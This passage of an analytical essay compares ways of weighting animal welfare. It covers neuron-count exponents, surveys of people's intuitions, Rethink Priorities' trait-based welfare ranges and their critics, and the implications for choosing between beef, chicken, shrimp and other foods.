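Tomasik thinks the right exponent may also depend on what we are comparing. He pictures a human brain as a million insect-sized parts and supposes that a punch in the face makes an extra 100,000 of them suffer. If a comparable injury makes an insect's whole brain suffer, the punch is 100,000 times as bad. A million to the power 5/6 is 100,000, so the exponent for injuries is 5/6.

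Suppose that in ten ordinary minutes the insect suffers for one minute. If a tenth of the person's million parts are suffering at any moment, their suffering over the ten minutes adds up to a million minutes. The person's ordinary life therefore contains a million times as much suffering as the insect's, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.

If this is right, we should use a lower exponent when deciding whether to prevent broken bones on farms than when deciding how many animals to breed. But the figure of 5/6 depends on the assumption that a punch affects a tenth of the brain's parts. If it affected a hundredth, the exponent would be 2/3. Tomasik calls the numbers contrived. He also cares more about a real insect than about an equally large part of a human brain, because the insect is more independent, so both exponents are probably too high by his own standards.

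### Grilo's range

In *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal welfare?*, Grilo compares charities using exponents from 0 to 2, but he considers only those up to 1 plausible. His best guess is 0.5. He reasons by analogy with economic production, where doubling the inputs usually no more than doubles the output. This gives an exponent between 0 and 1, and he takes the midpoint.

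The analogy between neurons and factory workers is weak. A factory with twice as many workers may run short of machines, but it is unclear what a brain with twice as many neurons would run short of. Some things also gain value faster than they grow. A telephone network with twice as many users is more than twice as useful, because each user can call more people.

Grilo's lowest positive exponent, 0.188, comes from fitting the formula to Bob Fischer's estimates of welfare ranges, which draw on many traits besides neuron count. Grilo plotted the logarithm of each estimate against the logarithm of the animal's neuron count relative to a human's, and fitted a straight line that gives humans a weight of 1. The line accounts for 78.6% of the variation in the estimates, so the formula is a convenient summary of Fischer's work, but it isn't separate evidence that neurons determine welfare. Animals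 with more neurons also tend to have larger bodies, so a formula based on body mass might fit well too.

Taking the midpoint is also a poor way to deal with uncertainty about the exponent. If every exponent from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a honeybee's average weight is about 1/11 of a person's, compared with 1/300 at the midpoint of 0.5. A chicken's average is 1/6, compared with 1/20 at the midpoint. The averages are higher because they depend mostly on the lowest exponents.

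But we could measure weight in honeybees instead of people. A person is worth 91,000 bees at an exponent of 1 and one bee at an exponent of 0. Averaged over that range, a person is worth about 7,900 bees. The same beliefs about the exponent therefore imply that a person is worth either 11 bees or 7,900, depending on which animal's weight we hold fixed. One reason to hold the human's weight fixed is that we know from experience how bad human pain can be, but not how bad a bee's can be.

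### Faster than linear

The argument for an exponent above 1 is based on how neurons are organised. At an exponent of 1, one brain with a billion neurons has the same weight as ten brains with a hundred million each. That seems wrong if consciousness comes from joining neurons into a complex whole, since the single brain can form patterns that the ten separate brains can't.

One version of this argument counts possible connections. A group of n neurons has about n² possible one-way connections, so weighting animals by possible connections would give an exponent of 2. But real neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others. A human neuron has about 7,000 connections on average and a honeybee neuron about 1,000. A person therefore has about 630,000 times as many connections as a bee, which corresponds to an exponent of only 1.17.

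Indirect connections may matter too. In a well-connected network, a signal can get from almost any neuron to any other in a few steps, so a large brain might combine information from far more neurons than each one connects to directly. But signals compete at every step, and many die out on the way. We would also need some reason to think that combining more information makes pain worse. Pain may be a simple enough function that its intensity levels off once a brain reaches a certain size, even if other kinds of experience keep getting richer.

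Trammell doubts that cutting up a brain could increase its total capacity for welfare, which counts against every exponent below 1, as the derivation above shows. But he also notes in *Experience size* that an exponent above 1 is awkward, because an artificial mind only slightly larger than a human's could then have a much greater capacity for welfare. Most people who accept that birds matter far more than insects probably wouldn't accept this, which supports his worry that their intuition about birds and insects is a bias.

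The most extreme version counts every possible group of neurons as a potential subject. The number of groups doubles with each extra neuron, so an animal with n neurons would have weight proportional to 2^n. A person with a thousand more neurons than her neighbour would then matter about 10^301 times as much. This conflicts with the view that weight rises smoothly, because even one extra neuron would double an animal's weight. Weight proportional to n^2 is compatible with that view, since adding one neuron to a human brain would raise the person's moral weight by about two parts in 86 billion.

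The organisation argument is most convincing for the simplest animals. If one neuron feels nothing and some larger number can feel pain, then over some range the capacity for pain must grow faster than neuron count. That doesn't imply that it still grows faster than neuron count between chickens and people.

### Asking people what animals are worth

For *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), Alexander asked Tumblr users who believed that animals had moral value to estimate how many of each animal equalled one adult human. Fifty people answered, including 21 vegetarians. For several animals, their median answers were close to the ratios of cortical neurons. For example, 53 cows have as many cortical neurons as one person, and the median respondent thought that 50 cows had the same moral value as one person.

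A commenter called Tibbar then put a similar survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 263 responses gave much higher values to animals, with a median of three cows to one human. In *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*, Alexander withdrew part of his claim. He noted that some of Tibbar's respondents seemed to have entered the same number for every animal to finish quickly, while his own had thought more about the subject. Four-fifths of his respondents knew of campaigns urging people to eat beef instead of chicken for moral reasons. But he accepted that he could no longer call his results a universal intuition.

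David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities tried to explain the difference with a larger survey of 526 people in the United States, also on Mechanical Turk. They paid about $8 an hour, compared with Tibbar's $1.20, and let people answer that no number of a given animal would equal one human. The table shows the median answers to all three surveys.

| Animals equal to one human | By cortical neurons | Alexander | Tibbar | Rethink Priorities, counting "no number" as infinity | Rethink Priorities, leaving out "no number" |
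|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 25 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns explain most of the disagreement. In *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number* (2019), Alexander recalled telling his respondents that they could leave an answer blank or enter 99999, which he would read as "basically infinity". Tibbar hadn't offered this option. Moss and Sleegers's medians were close to Alexander's for most animals when they counted "no number" as infinity, and closer to Tibbar's when they left those answers out.

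Neither method is satisfactory. Leaving out people who answer "no number" removes those who value the animal least, and it removes more of them for lobsters than for chimpanzees, so each median describes a different group. Keeping them in makes the median depend on how many people reject the comparison.

The choice greatly affects the exponent. If 1,000 chickens equal one human and a human has 320 times as many cortical neurons, the exponent is about 1.2. If 50 chickens equal one human, it is about 0.7. The same survey can therefore support a slope steeper or shallower than proportional. Tibbar's figure for chickens gives an exponent of about 0.6, and Alexander's gives about 1.1.

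People also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Depending on the animal, between 14% and 33% of Moss and Sleegers's respondents said that one animal was worth one human, and between 18% and 32% said that no number was enough. For chickens, the 40th percentile answer was 100, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.8, and the 60th percentile answer was 10,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.6. Alexander relayed Moss's point that the medians reflected a fragile balance between people who value every life equally and people who enter the largest number the box allows.

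Neuron counts still correlated strongly with the medians in every version of the data, and with most individuals' answers in the larger survey. But Moss and Sleegers found that the correlation remained high when they replaced the medians with ranks from 1 to 6. The surveys are therefore much better evidence of how people rank these animals than of how steeply value rises from one to the next.

### Whether agreement with intuition helps

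Alexander thought that his first result added "at least a little credibility to intuitive ways of thinking" about animals. Others might instead take the match between intuitions and neuron counts as support for the counts. Neither inference is strong unless we have independent reason to trust the intuitions or the neuron counts. Otherwise, the match could just mean that both favour animals that resemble us.

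The choice of animals makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. Chimpanzees and elephants have many more cortical neurons than chickens and lobsters, but they are also larger, have a reputation for intelligence and are easier to sympathise with. Ranking the animals by any of these features would give much the same order, as would Shriver's ranking by cuteness.

Lobsters are the most informative case because they are fairly large but have few neurons, fewer than ants. By neuron count, one human should equal 160,000 lobsters, but the median answer from Alexander's respondents was 4,000, which values each lobster 40 times as highly. A correspondent suggested to him that people assume such a big animal must be fairly advanced. Lobsters have no cortex, so their figure apparently comes from their whole nervous system, which makes the comparison less reliable.

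A further problem is that the question asks how many animals have the same moral value as a human, not how bad an hour of pain is for each. A respondent might value elephants because they are endangered, or cows because they are sacred in Hinduism, without believing that either feels pain more intensely than a pig. The answers also fit badly with behaviour. A reader of Moss and Sleegers's post pointed out that the average American eats more than 1,000 chickens in a lifetime. By the higher of their two medians, that many chickens are worth at least one human, yet few people regard a lifetime of eating chicken as comparable to killing someone. Moss expects that people would value animals less if they had to choose between saving a human and saving some number of animals.

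Moral theories arguably have to start from intuitions, so it is reasonable to prefer a weighting that matches them. But then the intuitions of the large minorities count too. People who think one chicken is worth one human are in effect choosing an exponent of 0, and those who say "no number" are rejecting the formula. Tomasik's exponent of 2/5 has the same weakness as the medians, since it depends on how he feels about cockroaches.

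A better survey would include small, unfamiliar animals that have more neurons than larger, familiar ones. Most people would probably guess that a chicken matters at least as much as an azure-winged magpie, which is much smaller but has three times as many neurons. If respondents who didn't know the counts still favoured the magpie, it would be harder to attribute the match with neuron count to a bias towards large or familiar animals.

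## Welfare ranges estimated from many traits

Neuron count is at best indirect evidence of how intensely an animal can feel. Rethink Priorities looked for broader evidence in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and covered eleven farmed species. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project and edited the book based on it, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer gives the main result as that many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than human ones. The project's median estimate of a chicken's welfare range is about a third of a human's, roughly 130 times the 1/390 that the neuron-count formula gives with an exponent of 1.

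### From traits to a number

Rethink Priorities assumed hedonism and unitarianism, so comparing species meant comparing the intensity of their best and worst feelings. Because nobody can measure this intensity directly, the researchers asked what good and bad feelings do for an animal. On one theory, feelings represent how good or bad the animal's situation is in a way that motivates it to act. Other theories hold that feelings provide a common scale for comparing options, or that they help the animal learn what to repeat and avoid. If any of these theories is right, animals that learn, choose and represent the world in more complex ways may also have a wider range of feeling.

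The researchers listed more than 90 traits that might bear on these functions, such as reversal learning, parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and responses to painkillers. Specialists then searched the literature on each species and gave a verdict on each trait. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives the probabilities assigned to the verdicts.

| Verdict | Probability that the animal has the trait |
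|---|---|
| Likely yes | 75% to 100% |
| Lean yes | 50% to 75% |
| Lean no | 25% to 50% |
| Likely no | 0% to 25% |
| Unknown | 0% |

For each trait, a computer program picks a probability at random from the relevant band and uses it to determine whether the animal has the trait. It then adds up the animal's traits and divides by the human total, assuming that humans have every trait. If a pig had 45 of 90 equally important traits, its welfare range would be half a human's. Traits that the researchers felt confident about count five times as much as the others. The program repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times to produce a spread of results.

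*Moral Weight Explainer* lists the eight models the team used to turn traits into welfare ranges. The simplest adds up all the traits. A second leaves out the social ones, and a third uses only those the team thought most important. Two more cube the total, so that an animal with half the human score gets an eighth of the human range. One emphasises signs of pleasure and pain, and another compares cognitive traits with emotional ones, following John Stuart Mill's idea that some pleasures are higher than others.

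The last of the eight, the undiluted experience model, reflects the idea that thinking dilutes feeling. It divides an animal's score for traits related to feeling by its score for cognitive traits. If humans scored 20 for feeling and 40 for cognition, their ratio would be 0.5. An animal that scored 10 for each would have a ratio of 1, and so twice the human welfare range.

A ninth model uses neuron count alone, with an exponent of 1. The final estimate weights all nine models equally, which fits Shriver's advice to treat neuron count as one measure among several.

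Rethink Priorities also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than people do. An animal's flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady to it. Animals with a higher frequency might fit more experience into each second. The team put the probability that this matters for welfare at 28%, so an animal with twice the human frequency gets a welfare range 28% larger.

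### The probability of sentience

The final step multiplies each welfare range by the probability that the animal is sentient. Duffy started from 2019 estimates by Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Wildeford, and adjusted them based on each animal's traits. A fly's ability to learn by simple conditioning, for example, is little evidence of sentience, because people can be conditioned without being aware of it. Duffy therefore raised an animal's probability only if the animal had more of the relevant traits than unconscious human processes do.

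An exponent of 1/4 keeps this adjustment small. An animal with twice as many traits as the unconscious processes gets a probability about 19% higher. Duffy called the exponent somewhat arbitrary and thought 1/2 or 1/6 equally justified. The evidence raised the median probability for pigs from 0.86 to 0.97. For bees it rose only from 0.41 to 0.42, so their figure is almost entirely the original guess.

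The table gives the published welfare ranges after all these adjustments, as fractions of the human range. Under the models, the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.97 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.90 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.78 |
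| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.33 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.42 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.33 |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | 0.33 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.31 |
| Crab | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | 0.31 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.22 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.04 |

The zeros are very small numbers that round to zero. Nobody had studied the sentience of shrimp for the project, so shrimp are assigned the starting probability for crabs. Duffy also estimated the probability of sentience for several animals without a welfare range. The medians are 0.95 for cows, 0.33 for fruit flies, 0.23 for ants, 0.21 for spiders, 0.04 for earthworms and sea hares, and 0.004 for roundworms.

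### What the numbers mean

The chicken's 0.332 is the range between its best and worst feelings at a given time, as a fraction of the human range, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. To compare whole lives, we also have to consider how long they last. In Rethink Priorities' example, an animal with half the human range that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a person who lives for 80. For humans, "best" here means the average welfare of someone in full health, which is presumably well below the greatest pleasure a person could feel.

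A welfare range also doesn't show where zero falls within it. The earlier example of a hen leaving her cage assumed that chicken welfare runs from −5 to 5, which made the gain 1.25 units. If it ran from −9 to 1 instead, the same reform would produce a gain of 2.25 units, nearly twice as much.

The medians also combine how much an animal could feel with how likely it is to feel anything, so the salmon's 0.056 doesn't mean that a salmon's worst pain is about a twentieth as bad as a person's. Dividing by the probability of sentience gives the range for an animal that is definitely sentient, which is roughly 0.53 for pigs, 0.37 for chickens, 0.17 for salmon and 0.1 for shrimp.

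Rethink Priorities is more confident about some broad claims than about these figures. Assuming the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are within a factor of ten of the human range. It is 70% confident that none of the four has more than twice the range of another. It attributes the low scores for fish mostly to a lack of research. It is 60% confident that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of those of these vertebrates.

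These claims rule out most versions of the neuron-count formula. The exponent would have to be below 0.39 to put a chicken within a factor of ten of a person. Grilo's exponent of 0.188, which he fitted to the book's estimates, meets this condition.

The book's estimates differ from the earlier ones, some by a lot. Its means are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.27 for octopuses, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. The mean is 2.7 times the earlier median for carp and 5.6 times for black soldier flies. Readers have quoted the book's figure for shrimp as both 0.08 and 0.27, but either is well above the earlier 0.031. Fischer has since said that Rethink Priorities stands behind only the book's estimates, which don't cover larvae such as silkworms.

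### How much the neuron counts matter

Duffy calculated the results with and without the neuron-count model. The figures for all nine models differ slightly from the published ones.

| Animal | Neuron-count model alone | Median, other eight models | Median, all nine | 5th percentile, other eight | 5th percentile, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.0054 | 0.565 | 0.512 | 0.199 | 0.005 |
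| Chicken | 0.0024 | 0.368 | 0.327 | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Octopus | 0.0054 | 0.271 | 0.238 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Salmon | 0.00016 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Bee | 0.0000013 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Shrimp | 0.000001 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0 |

Adding the neuron-count model hardly changes the median welfare ranges for pigs and chickens, but it greatly lowers the 5th percentiles. The model supplies about 11% of the results, and nearly all of these are at the bottom, so the lowest 5% come almost entirely from it. The median falls only to about the 44th percentile of the other models' results, and it would fall no further if the neuron-count model gave a chicken a billionth of the human range.

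For the same reason, correcting errors in the neuron counts would barely change the medians. Duffy's ratio for pigs implies about 460 million neurons, compared with Fabiano's 2.2 billion, and the ratio for bees implies about 110,000, compared with 950,000.

Using the mean instead of the median wouldn't give neuron counts much more influence, because an average can't fall by more than a ninth when one of nine models goes to zero. But this result depends on holding the human's weight fixed, as did the result of averaging over exponents. If the other eight models all gave a chicken a weight of 0.368, the average of all nine would make a person worth about three chickens. Averaging the number of chickens a person is worth would give 48 instead, because the figure from the neuron-count model is 410.

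Fischer sees the weight on neuron counts as a compromise with people who take them more seriously than he does. He adds that some ways of including them would raise the estimates for invertebrates. The team also left out several other models. An equality model, which gave all animals the same range as humans, might have seemed biased in the animals' favour, and a model based on quantitative measurements was missing too much data. The book gives the equality model a weight of 10%, a model based on the nervous system 30%, and a simple count of traits 60%.

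### Traits that come in degrees

The method's most obvious weakness is that it treats each trait as something an animal either has or lacks. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* points out that shrimps and bonobos are both "social", although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Counting the trait equally for both makes shrimps look more like bonobos than they are.

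Fischer accepts this limitation. He says that if there turned out to be ten levels of reversal learning and shrimps reached only the second, his results could change significantly. If shrimps had each of their traits to only a fifth of the human degree, their welfare range, assuming sentience, would fall from about 0.1 to 0.02. But the literature rarely reports the degree to which an animal has a trait, and Fischer worries that guessing would introduce a bias towards humans.

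The worry is reasonable, but scoring every trait as either present or absent also creates a bias, which probably makes the gap between humans and other animals too small. Humans already have the maximum score, so scoring traits by degree could only lower other animals' scores relative to ours, unless some animals have more of a trait than humans do.

### Missing evidence

Missing evidence, by contrast, lowers the scores of animals that attract little research, because a trait that nobody has studied in a species counts as absent. Researchers know much more about pigs than about shrimps, which explains part of the difference between the two animals' estimated welfare ranges. On the other hand, the literature contains few negative results, because scientists tend to study traits they expect to find, and to publish when they find them. Fischer agrees that this may make the estimates too high.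 He thinks a discount of 25% to 50% might make sense, but not one of 90%.

The scoring also gives an animal more credit for weak evidence against a trait than for no evidence. "Lean no" counts as a 37.5% probability, on average, that the animal has the trait, while "unknown" counts as zero. A paper suggesting that shrimps probably can't do something could therefore increase their welfare range. If researchers studied every trait in an animal and concluded "likely no" each time, the simplest model would still give it an eighth of the human range.

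This helps to explain the complaint in *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* that the scoring system made tiny weights very unlikely. The paper calls for a new project that would start almost from scratch, with more sceptics of animal sentience and without anyone who worked directly on the first. Fixing some of the scoring problems wouldn't require a new team. For example, giving unknown traits the same probability as "lean no" would stop evidence against a trait from raising an animal's score, though it would also raise the scores of animals that nobody has studied.

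In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Nick Laing makes a related criticism. He observes that, despite the modelling, an animal's median welfare range is roughly its probability of sentience multiplied by the percentage of behavioural traits it has. Most of the models reuse the same traits with different weights, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Which traits to count

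A list of traits can produce almost any result if we are free to choose what goes on it. Suppose the list has ten traits and a chicken has them all. A chicken's welfare range then equals a human's. If we add 90 traits that only humans have, the chicken's range falls to a tenth of a human's, although we have learned nothing about chickens. *Reasons To Be Skeptical* makes a similar point about the 48 traits in the book's main model. If there were 5,000, more sophisticated animals would probably have many more of them, and the gaps between species would grow.

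Fischer defends the list by saying that a trait belongs on it only if some version of hedonism or some theory of good and bad feelings connects it with welfare. The ability to read wouldn't qualify just because people have it. This rule narrows the choice but doesn't settle how finely to divide the traits, so learning could count as one item or twenty. Fischer also favours including doubtful traits, because nobody can independently check which traits predict how intensely an animal can feel.

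That lack of an independent check is the most serious problem with the method. *Moral Weight Explainer* describes the assumed link between a trait and welfare range as typically "a weak positive correlation". A weak correlation would justify a small adjustment to an existing estimate, but here we have no earlier estimate, and the simplest model makes welfare range directly proportional to the number of traits. An animal with half the traits might have pains half as intense as ours, just as intense, or a thousandth as intense, and recounting the traits wouldn't help us decide.

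Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, explains why more data may not solve this. Two animals can differ both in what they feel and in how their feelings relate to what we measure. If a pig and a sheep react equally strongly to the same injury, they might be in equal pain, or the sheep might be in more pain but show less of it, and our measurements would be the same in both cases.

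The estimates also depend on how the scores are combined. If a sentient bee has 17% of the human score, a simple count gives it a welfare range of 0.17, but cubing the score gives it 0.005. *Reasons To Be Skeptical* says other formulas are easy to defend, for example if some traits multiply each other's effects. A commenter on Laing's post complained that the book seems to justify the weights of its three models in only one line, and worried that the weights were close to arbitrary. Fischer replied to the sceptical post that he agreed with all the limitations it listed, several of which his team had pointed out from the start.

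People who reject the project's philosophical assumptions can still adjust its results. If goods other than pleasure matter, Fischer thinks the animals' ranges might shrink by about two-thirds, which would lower a chicken's from 0.332 to about 0.11. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that the choice of theory probably changes the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. Someone who follows Kagan in giving animals a lower moral status could apply a further discount.

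### Why bees beat salmon

A bee's median welfare range is higher than a salmon's, which even Fischer finds implausible. He let the result stand because he was wary of a bias towards vertebrates and because bees are impressive animals. The plausible ranges for bees and salmon also overlap a great deal, and he knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores.

The last reason is weaker than the others. Dividing the medians by the probabilities of sentience gives about 0.17 for both animals, so the bee is ahead almost entirely because it has a 42% probability of sentience and the salmon only 33%. The 2019 estimates didn't include salmon, so Duffy gave salmon and carp the starting probability for crabs. As a result, salmon ended up with about the same probability of sentience as fruit flies. If salmon were as likely to be sentient as chickens, the salmon's range would be about 0.15, twice the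 bee's. Using another vertebrate's probability would hardly be more arbitrary than using the crab's.

The result also shows how hard it is to judge these estimates by whether they seem right. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer thinks that if the project's assumptions implied that chickens and humans could have about the same amount of welfare at a time, that alone wouldn't be a good enough reason to reject them. People's intuitions about chickens may reflect how much chickens matter to them, rather than how strongly chickens feel, and may also reflect a dislike of the practical consequences. This is a good reason not to dismiss an estimate just because it's surprising, but it doesn't make the estimate more likely to be correct.

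### Very wide ranges

The pig's 90% range runs from 0.005 to 1.031, about a 200-fold difference. The shrimp's runs from almost zero to above the human value, partly because the undiluted experience model gives high scores to animals with few cognitive traits. Someone could cite the same results to argue that shrimps barely matter or that they matter as much as people.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Duffy explains that they reflect uncertainty within the method but not about the method itself. The book's 0.08 for a shrimp is about 80,000 times what the neuron-count model gives. If we aren't sure that counting traits is better than counting neurons, the range should cover most of that gap. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders, though it thinks they are the best available.

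The gap matters most for very simple animals. *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, which prompted a debate in April 2026, argues that evidence about whether such animals are sentient doesn't show that their welfare ranges are large enough to matter. A critic could reply that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume a reasonable chance that their ranges aren't tiny. The disagreement is largely about what to believe before looking at the evidence, and the list of traits can't settle that. If a worm is 4% likely to be sentient, its expected range could still be either a hundredth or a billionth of a person's.

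### Many small thresholds

Counting traits avoids the single cutoff that a minimum neuron count would create, but each yes-or-no trait has its own threshold. One of two nearly identical fish might be just good enough at reversal learning to count as having that trait, while the other is not. If there are 48 equally important traits, the first fish's welfare range is higher by 1/48 of the human range. Under the neuron-count formula with an exponent of 1, the same increase would require about 1.8 billion extra neurons, or eight times as many as a chicken has.

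Gaining one more trait, worth 1/48, would raise the welfare range of a pig with half the traits by only 4%, but it would double that of a very simple animal with just one trait. The jumps therefore make the most difference among very simple animals, which the smooth view was supposed to work best for.

Averaging across simulation runs smooths out these jumps but doesn't remove them. If a fish has a 60% chance of having a trait, its average credit for that trait is 0.6, and better evidence might raise this to 0.7. But in each run the fish either has the trait or doesn't, so the intermediate values reflect our uncertainty. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can produce a smooth curve of expected weights in the same way.

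These thresholds come from how the researchers score the traits, and hedonism doesn't require them. Most could disappear if studies measured how well each species did. Reversal learning would be a good place to start, since experimenters can already count how many attempts an animal needs before it changes its behaviour. Parental care is harder to measure. A hen and a human mother both look after their young, but Fischer sees no way to measure the difference without controversial assumptions that would probably favour humans.

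## What the weighting changes in diets, farm reform, charity and law

A chicken's weight is 0.332 if we count traits and 1/390 if we count neurons with an exponent of 1, but some choices don't depend on which figure we use. Someone choosing between two reforms for hens multiplies the benefits of both by the same weight, so the better reform stays better. In a choice between species, the weight matters only if it is large or small enough to change which option is better.

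### Beef or chicken

Alexander's comparison favours beef over chicken unless a cow matters 135 times as much as a chicken. Counting one cow as 20 chickens, *Moral Costs Of Chicken Vs. Beef* puts the yearly saving from eating beef at the equivalent of 60 chickens. The correct figure is 70, because the calculation should subtract half a cow instead of a whole one.

The tie depends slightly on how much meat each animal is estimated to yield. Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024) gives 360 kilograms for a cow and 1.7 for a chicken, or about 200 chickens per cow. Reducing Suffering's *How much direct suffering is caused by various animal foods* counts only boneless meat and gives 212 and 1.9 kilograms, or about 110 chickens per cow.

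The break-even ratio changes much more if we count days of life instead of animals. A beef cow lives for about 395 days and a chicken raised for meat for about 42, according to the same page. Alexander's 250,000 calories therefore take 244 days of a cow's life or 3,500 days of chickens' lives, so the diets are equally bad if a cow's day matters about 14 times as much as a chicken's. People have reason to count animals if they object mainly to killing, and days if they object to the conditions on farms.

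The formula also requires a neuron count for cows, which nobody has measured directly. The table uses Herculano-Houzel's estimate of about 3 billion, cited on Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2013). Rethink Priorities published no welfare range for cows, so the cow row uses the pig's. An all-chicken diet comes to 83 chickens, or 3,500 chicken-days.

| Weighting | Chickens equal to one cow | All-beef diet, in chickens | All-beef diet, in chicken-days |
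|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (a = 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 244 |
| Rethink Priorities' medians | 1.6 | 1 | 380 |
| a = 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 900 |
| a = 1 | 14 | 8 | 3,300 |
| a = 2 | 184 | 114 | 45,000 |

Beef is far better than chicken by either measure at exponents up to 0.5. At an exponent of 1, it is still ten times better by number of animals, but the two diets are nearly tied by days. Fabiano's substitute for the missing cow neuron count, the greater kudu's 6.1 billion, would make beef nearly twice as bad as chicken by days. At an exponent of 2, beef is worse by both measures.

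When chicken and beef are nearly tied, the result depends on how bad each animal's days are. Our World in Data cites a British study in which chicken farms failed most of the minimum standards for a good life, while beef farms met all but one. Tomasik notes that American beef cattle spend about seven months grazing and six in feedlots, and guesses that a hen in a battery cage suffers about four times as intensely per day as a beef cow. If a meat chicken's day is even twice as bad as a cow's, relative to what each animal can feel, then at an exponent of 1 beef is clearly better using the lower cow neuron count and about level with chicken using the higher one.

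Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, avoids such multipliers in its *Animal Product Impact Scales* estimates. It counts every day of life equally because it thinks guesses about quality of life are prone to bias. But treating all days as equally bad is also a guess, and it may be wrong for cattle, whose lives may be good. *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* treats the lives of beef and dairy cattle as good on balance. If that is right, giving cows more weight makes beef look better, because the weight multiplies a benefit.

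### Other foods

The table below makes the same comparison for other foods, using Tomasik's figures for lifespan and yield. The first column of numbers gives days of life per kilogram. The others convert these into chicken-days, again using the pig's welfare range for cattle. The salmon figure at a = 1 uses the estimate of 130 million neurons extrapolated from body weight.

| Food | Days per kilogram | With Rethink Priorities' medians | With a = 1 |
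|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed salmon | 320 | 54 | 188 |
| Battery-cage eggs | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Chicken | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Pork | 2.8 | 4.4 | 28 |
| Beef | 1.9 | 2.9 | 25 |
| Milk | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.8 |

With weights proportional to neuron count, eggs, chicken, pork and beef are so close that small errors could put them in any order. The usual advice to give up chicken and eggs before beef and pork then depends entirely on how the animals live. Milk is mostly water, but it stays far below the rest even per calorie. Salmon would fall from 188 to about 14 if we used the older figure of 10 million neurons, so it is either the worst food in the list or one of the better ones, depending on which count we use.

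These figures leave out some of the deaths the farms cause, such as those of male chicks and of wild fish caught for feed. Faunalytics includes them. *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (Bryant, 2026) updated its American estimates and added British ones. In both countries, chicken, fish and eggs involve the most animal deaths and days of suffering per serving, and dairy products the least. A serving of chicken luncheon meat involves more than nine days of suffering. The update also corrected an error, so that a wild anchovy fed to a farm animal now counts as suffering for one day instead of for that animal's whole lifespan.

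Faunalytics gives every species the same weight, so its rankings match those produced by an exponent of 0. *If you're going to eat animals, eat beef and dairy* reached the conclusion in its title by putting Rethink Priorities' weights into Tomasik's calculator. The advice to eat dairy holds at any exponent up to 1, but the advice to eat beef holds only at a lower exponent or on the assumption that cattle live better than chickens.

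The choice of weighting can reverse the ranking of shrimp and chicken. Producing a kilogram of shrimp takes about 9,900 days of shrimp life, according to the Faunalytics figures that Grilo used. Under Rethink Priorities' medians, this equals about 930 chicken-days, so shrimp is far worse than chicken. If weight is instead proportional to neuron count (an exponent of 1), with about 86,000 neurons per shrimp, the total is about four chicken-days and shrimp is better than chicken.

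### The carbon cost of beef

By Alexander's figures, 1,000 calories of beef produce greenhouse gases equivalent to about ten kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with about two kilograms for chicken. An all-beef diet therefore adds about two tonnes a year.

Alexander estimated that offsetting this would cost about $22, while sparing enough chickens to make up for an all-chicken diet might cost $360, based on a very uncertain estimate of $6 per chicken. But he warned against treating these prices as measures of harm. If a charity could undo a terrible harm for a dollar and nobody paid, the harm would be just as terrible. The prices are useful only to people who buy the offsets.

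Grilo (2024), in *Replacing chicken meat with beef or pork is better than the reverse*, estimated that replacing one serving of beef with chicken prevents 6.44 kilograms of emissions, which would deprive people of a total of 15.6 minutes of healthy life, mostly after 2055. The swap also adds about 28 hours of "annoying" pain, 29 hours of "hurtful" pain, 4.6 hours of "disabling" pain and 2.8 seconds of "excruciating" pain. He concluded that the climate benefit doesn't justify the pain.

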